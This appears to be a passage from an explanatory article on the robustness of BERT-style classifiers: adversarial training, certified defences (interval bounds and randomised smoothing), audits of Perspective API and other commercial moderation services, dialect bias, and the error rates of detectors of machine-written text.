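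Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on film sentences with five random seeds and found no significant gain in robustness. The earlier studies don't report results from several seeds, so chance may explain part of their smaller gains. Training on adversarial examples can also teach the classifier something false if a changed sentence keeps a label that no longer fits, as when one containing "sappy motorbike" is still labelled positive. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples from 9,595 training sentences, and adding them to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences. The strictly filtered attack produced only 825 examples, and adding those didn't lower accuracy or improve robustness.

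A fixed set of examples also goes out of date, because retraining changes which edits work. SP-Defense, the defence in the single-word study, therefore generates new examples throughout training. For half of each batch, it uses gradients to pick the single-word change that should hurt the current classifier most. The other half mixes original texts with random replacements and words typical of other labels. The table compares SP-Defense with random replacement alone and with A2T, an attack designed for adversarial training. Each cell gives BERT-base's ordinary accuracy, then SP-Attack's success rate, in per cent.

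| Extra training | News topics (AG) | Film reviews (MR) | Film sentences (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 82.7 | 87.7 / 93.5 | 80.6 / 82.1 |
| Random replacement | 92.0 / 66.2 | 87.5 / 84.2 | 79.8 / 77.9 |
| A2T | 93.4 / 62.7 | 88.3 / 69.3 | 80.4 / 69.5 |
| SP-Defense | 94.3 / 33.7 | 87.5 / 61.8 | 79.3 / 68.8 |

The MIT article's best case, a cut in attack success from 66% to 33.7%, comes from news-topic classification. The 66% is the rate for a classifier trained with random replacements; without any defence, the rate was 82.7%. SP-Defense raised BERT's accuracy under attack from about 16% to 63% on news topics, but only from 6% to 33% on film reviews. It made no difference for DistilBERT on film reviews, where the attack success rate was 73.2% before and 73.4% after.

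A defence may resist only the attack it was trained on, so results against other attacks matter more. In 20 of 24 comparisons, SP-Defense also lowered the success rates of TextFooler and two other attacks that can change several words.

SP-Defense keeps a text's original label whichever word it substitutes, so it may also teach BERT to ignore words that matter. After the defence, ρ on the training film reviews was 99.8%, meaning that almost no single-word substitution could change BERT's answer, even though replacing "good" with "bad" in a short review should change it. Memorisation of the training texts may partly explain this figure, since ρ was lower on test reviews, at 83.1%. A test of negation, such as CheckList's, would show whether the defence had this side effect.

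### Why checking every variant fails

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a text is safe, because a better search might succeed. A proof has to cover every allowed version, and there are too many to try. If each word in a ten-word review has five possible substitutes, it has six options including the original, and the review has

6¹⁰ = 60,466,176

versions. At 1,000 texts a second, checking them all would take almost 17 hours. For a twenty-word review, it would take more than 100,000 years.

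Certified robustness replaces the list with a mathematical argument that no version in the set can change the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. For the same classifier and the same set of edits,

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ ordinary accuracy.

The true worst case therefore lies between what a proof guarantees and what the best attack leaves standing.

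### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each word's vector with a box that contains the vectors of the word and all its substitutes. For every entry, the box records the lowest and highest value. The method then works out how low and how high each number in the network can go, one layer at a time. If the inputs x of a layer z = Wx + b lie between l and u, let m = (l + u)/2 be the middle of the box and r = (u − l)/2 its half-width. The outputs then lie between

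Wm + b − |W|r and Wm + b + |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. If the right label's lowest possible score at the end is above every other label's highest, no combination of substitutes can change the label.

For example, a classifier might call a one-word review positive if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero, where (x₁, x₂) is the word's vector. If "good" has the vector (1, 0) and its only substitute, "fine", has (0.8, 0.1), the smallest box containing both vectors runs from 0.8 to 1 in the first entry and from 0 to 0.1 in the second. Scores in this box lie between 0.3 and 0.6, so the classifier must call both words positive.

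Now suppose "fine" has the vector (0, 1). Both words score 0.5, so the classifier is right either way. But the box also contains (0, 0), which belongs to neither word and scores −0.5. Scores across the box range from −0.5 to 1.5, so the proof fails even though no attack could succeed.

Interval bounds get looser from layer to layer. Self-attention loosens them further because it multiplies queries by keys when both are known only to within a range. The bounds on an ordinary twelve-layer BERT are therefore usually too wide to prove robustness. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues derived tighter bounds for transformers, but tested them only on networks with a few layers.

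Developers can train a network to keep its bounds narrow by minimising the highest loss within them. Robin Jia and colleagues did this in 2019 with networks smaller than BERT. The networks were 75% accurate on IMDb reviews when the researchers searched for the worst substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on randomly altered texts. These figures measure accuracy under attack, so the certified accuracies can't be higher. Morris and colleagues mention that Po-Sen Huang and colleagues also used interval bounds in 2019, against edits within a set number of characters.

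Interval training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, because a network that must give the same answer for a whole box can't use fine differences between the words in it. In an invented example, a classifier gets 880 of 1,000 reviews right after ordinary training, with none certified, and 820 right after interval training, with 700 certified. Certified accuracy rises from zero to 70%, while ordinary accuracy falls from 88% to 82%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often anyone attacks the classifier, since without attacks the only effect is more mistakes.

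### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not track numbers through the layers, so it can be applied to a classifier of any size. In 2020, Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu adapted it to word substitutions in a method called SAFER, which they used to certify BERT classifiers.

The method replaces every word in a text with a random choice from its set of similar words, classifies the result, and repeats this many times. It then returns the most frequent label. Swapping "good" for "fine" has a limited effect because their sets share many words, so the original and altered texts often produce the same random versions.

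Suppose that any word and its substitute share at least a fraction q of their neighbours, with all the sets the same size. If an attacker changes R words, the random choices can still coincide at all R positions with probability at least qᴿ. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most 1 − qᴿ. If p_A is the probability of the most frequent label and p_B that of the runner-up, the answer is safe whenever

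p_A − p_B > 2(1 − qᴿ).

For two labels with p_A = 0.85 and p_B = 0.15, and with q = 0.9, the left side is 0.70. With four changed words, the right side is 2 × (1 − 0.656), or about 0.69, so the label is guaranteed not to change. With five, the right side is 0.82 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Using a thousand random versions of a text means running the classifier a thousand times for each prediction, which loses much of the speed that makes encoders attractive. The label probabilities are also estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. Scrambling the words can also lower accuracy on ordinary texts, although fine-tuning on scrambled texts helps the classifier adapt to them.

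Certificates of either kind cover only the edits in the defined set. A proof about synonyms doesn't apply to misspellings or to paraphrases like GPT-4o's, which reorder the sentence. Any mistakes in the lists of similar words also affect what the proof covers. If "motorbike" is on the list for "ride", the classifier can be certified on that film review only if it gives both versions the same label.

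## Audits of classifiers in use

An audit tests a classifier already in use, such as the toxicity filter behind a news site's comment section. Unlike a laboratory test of a freshly fine-tuned BERT, it covers the model, thresholds and updates that affect users. But many providers give outsiders no access to the weights or training data, and some don't disclose the architecture. Outside auditors also have to supply their own test texts, since usually only the provider and its customers can see the texts the classifier processes.

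### Perspective API

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, which at its peak processed 500 million requests a day. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with moving to another tool.

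Perspective is only partly BERT-style. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective's documentation describes "multilingual BERT-based models". But in *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022), Jigsaw's own staff used BERT to score 28 million comments and trained a much simpler convolutional network on those scores. The model that handled English comments may therefore have been a network of this simpler kind.

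The difference matters because the student matched its teacher on the usual test, Civil Comments, but did worse on HateCheck, where its AUC was 0.664, compared with 0.831 for the teacher. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The student did worse in 22 of HateCheck's 29 categories, with some of the largest gaps on negation and swapped letters. Laboratory results for BERT may therefore be a poor guide to how a service that runs a distilled copy behaves.

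In December 2021, Jigsaw added ten languages with a different design, which *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes. It is a transformer encoder with 268 million parameters that reads bytes instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. At each position i, it considers blocks of one to four bytes and averages their vectors,

x̂ᵢ = Σ_b P_b,ᵢ x_b,ᵢ,

where x_b,ᵢ is the vector for the block of b bytes and P_b,ᵢ is a learned weight. A misspelling changes only a few bytes, so it should do less damage here than it does with BERT's tokenizer. When the researchers disguised letters at random, every model got worse, but a smaller version of the byte model stayed ahead of a BERT trained on the same data.

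### What a score means

A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a comment has a 90% chance of being toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, and few comment sections are like that. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on such a dataset. On a website where a share π of comments is toxic, a score s would then correspond to odds of

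s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π).

With s = 0.9 and π = 0.05, the odds are 9 × 0.053, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. A website that automatically deleted comments with this score would be wrong about two times in three. (Jigsaw itself advises against full automation.)

Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier whose score measures the wrong thing. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites a study of tweets by members of Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. It also cites an evaluation of hate-speech detection in real-world settings, in which Perspective did very poorly but still better than academic models.

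### Silent updates

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic continuations. The original scores, from 2020 or earlier, put 21,744 prompts above the toxicity threshold of 0.5. When the prompts were rescored in February 2023, 11,676 were above it, 46% fewer (the paper's text gives 49%).

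The newer scores may well be more accurate, but comparing them with older scores is misleading, and researchers often copied older results instead of scoring the texts again. For the same texts from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, the average score of the most toxic continuation per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with UDDIA's published figure could have mistaken the effect of an update to Perspective for an improvement over UDDIA.

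Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the 37 language models on HELM, a public leaderboard. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had nearly the same score, so small changes could move them many places.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to use it to score new texts or rescore old ones. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use as a reference point for old results.

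### Five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services. They used four datasets: ToxiGen (partly machine-written, with much implicit hate), SBIC (stereotypes and implicit hate from real posts), HateXplain (short, explicit posts) and Civil Comments. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, then the percentage of hateful or toxic texts that it missed.

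| Service | Documented architecture | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | Not disclosed | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.5 / 8.1 |
| Google Natural Language | PaLM 2, a generative model | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 1.8 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | Not disclosed | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 20.4 / 28.1 |
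| OpenAI Moderation | Not disclosed | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 17.1 / 25.6 |
| Perspective | BERT-based (see above) | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 3.3 / 20.9 |

(OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a mistake. The same table gives it an accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen, half of which is hateful, and that implies that it missed about 54%.)

Some of these errors come from the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective had a higher AUC than Amazon (0.829 against 0.792) but a lower accuracy (61.6% against 70.4%). Perspective ranked the texts better, but it scored most of the hateful ones below the threshold. A customer could fix part of this by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

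Perspective's AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments and no higher than 0.83 on the other datasets. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, and Chvasta and colleagues trained their BERT teacher partly on it, so the Civil Comments test data probably resembled Perspective's training data.

The services tended to over-moderate texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Google's service was the most extreme, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. The services more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, as well as implicit hate in general, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

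Error rates can differ between groups because some groups' texts are harder to judge or have worse labels. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also swapped identity words while keeping the rest of each sentence the same. In one example, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42. Across the services, words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score most consistently, with an average increase of 0.24 for "gay". Words for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white". Google's service had many false alarms on texts about Muslims, but swapping in words for Muslims had no large effect on its scores, so other words in those texts may have caused the false alarms.

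The researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but only 6% of Perspective's. Slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's false alarms. The researchers judged another 13% of Perspective's false alarms to be hateful after all, so the error rates partly reflect disputed labels.

To find out which words influenced a service's output, the auditors estimated Shapley values by replacing words with BERT's mask token. A service with a different tokenizer may treat that token as ordinary text, so the word scores are less certain for the closed services than for a known BERT model.

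### Dialect and the limits of outside tests

A toxicity classifier that mistakes dialect for abuse can silence people for how they write. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* reports that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English and that earlier studies had found the same pattern in academic classifiers. This bias can also affect language models, because developers have used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from training data, which leaves less of the dialect for the models to learn from.

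The 2025 audit adds only a little evidence on dialect bias. It attributed 5% of Perspective's false alarms to dialect, and 7% of Amazon's and OpenAI's. Because these are shares of the errors, they don't show how often a service flags harmless text in African American English, or whether it flags harmless text in other English less often. To test this directly, researchers could submit the same messages in African American English and in another variety of English.

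Maarten Sap and colleagues found in earlier work that surface markers of African American English correlated with hate-speech labels, so a classifier trained on such labels could learn to use dialect as a shortcut. Outsiders can't establish whether this happened in Perspective. Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were, so an auditor can measure a disparity but can't tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

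Researchers can audit released classifiers in more ways than unreleased ones. Detoxify is a widely used set of open toxicity models, which are BERT-style encoders fine-tuned on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. According to the documentation, the models score profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. Because the weights are public, researchers could use amnesic probing to test whether Detoxify relies on dialect.

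### Detectors of machine-written text

RoBERTa is also a common basis for detectors that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. OpenAI released an early one in 2019, fine-tuned to recognise the output of its model GPT-2. These detectors learn from the output of particular generators, and people then use them on text from other generators.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, tested eight open and four closed detectors of AI-generated text on over 6 million texts from 11 language models, covering 8 domains. The detectors were easy to fool, although many on the market are advertised as at least 99% accurate. They failed on text from unfamiliar generators and on text edited to evade detection. Changing how a generator picks its next word, or penalising it for repeating itself, could also mislead them. The detectors had various designs and were not all based on RoBERTa,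 but the RoBERTa detector in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* also had trouble with unfamiliar benchmarks.

An accuracy of 99% doesn't show how the errors divide between human-written and machine-written texts. Any detector can catch more machine-written text if its threshold is lowered, but it will then flag more human-written text too. To compare detectors fairly, researchers have to set each threshold so that all of them flag the same share of human-written texts, called the false-positive rate. This rate can change with the kind of text, so a threshold that flags 1% of human-written news articles may flag a larger share of essays by people writing in their second language.

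### Many false accusations from a low error rate

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if few texts are machine-written. Let π be the share that is machine-written, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of flagged texts that a person wrote is

f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + rπ].

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

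| Machine-written essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 20 (0.2%) | 18 | 100 | 85% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The number of guilty students changes, but the number of innocent students it flags stays between 80 and 100.

An unfamiliar generator raises the share of accusations that are false. If students in the second row switch to a new language model and the detector catches only 40% of that model's essays, it correctly flags 80 essays and still wrongly flags 98, so 55% of the accusations are false. The university would see fewer flags, but it couldn't tell from the flags alone whether the detector was missing more essays or fewer students were cheating.
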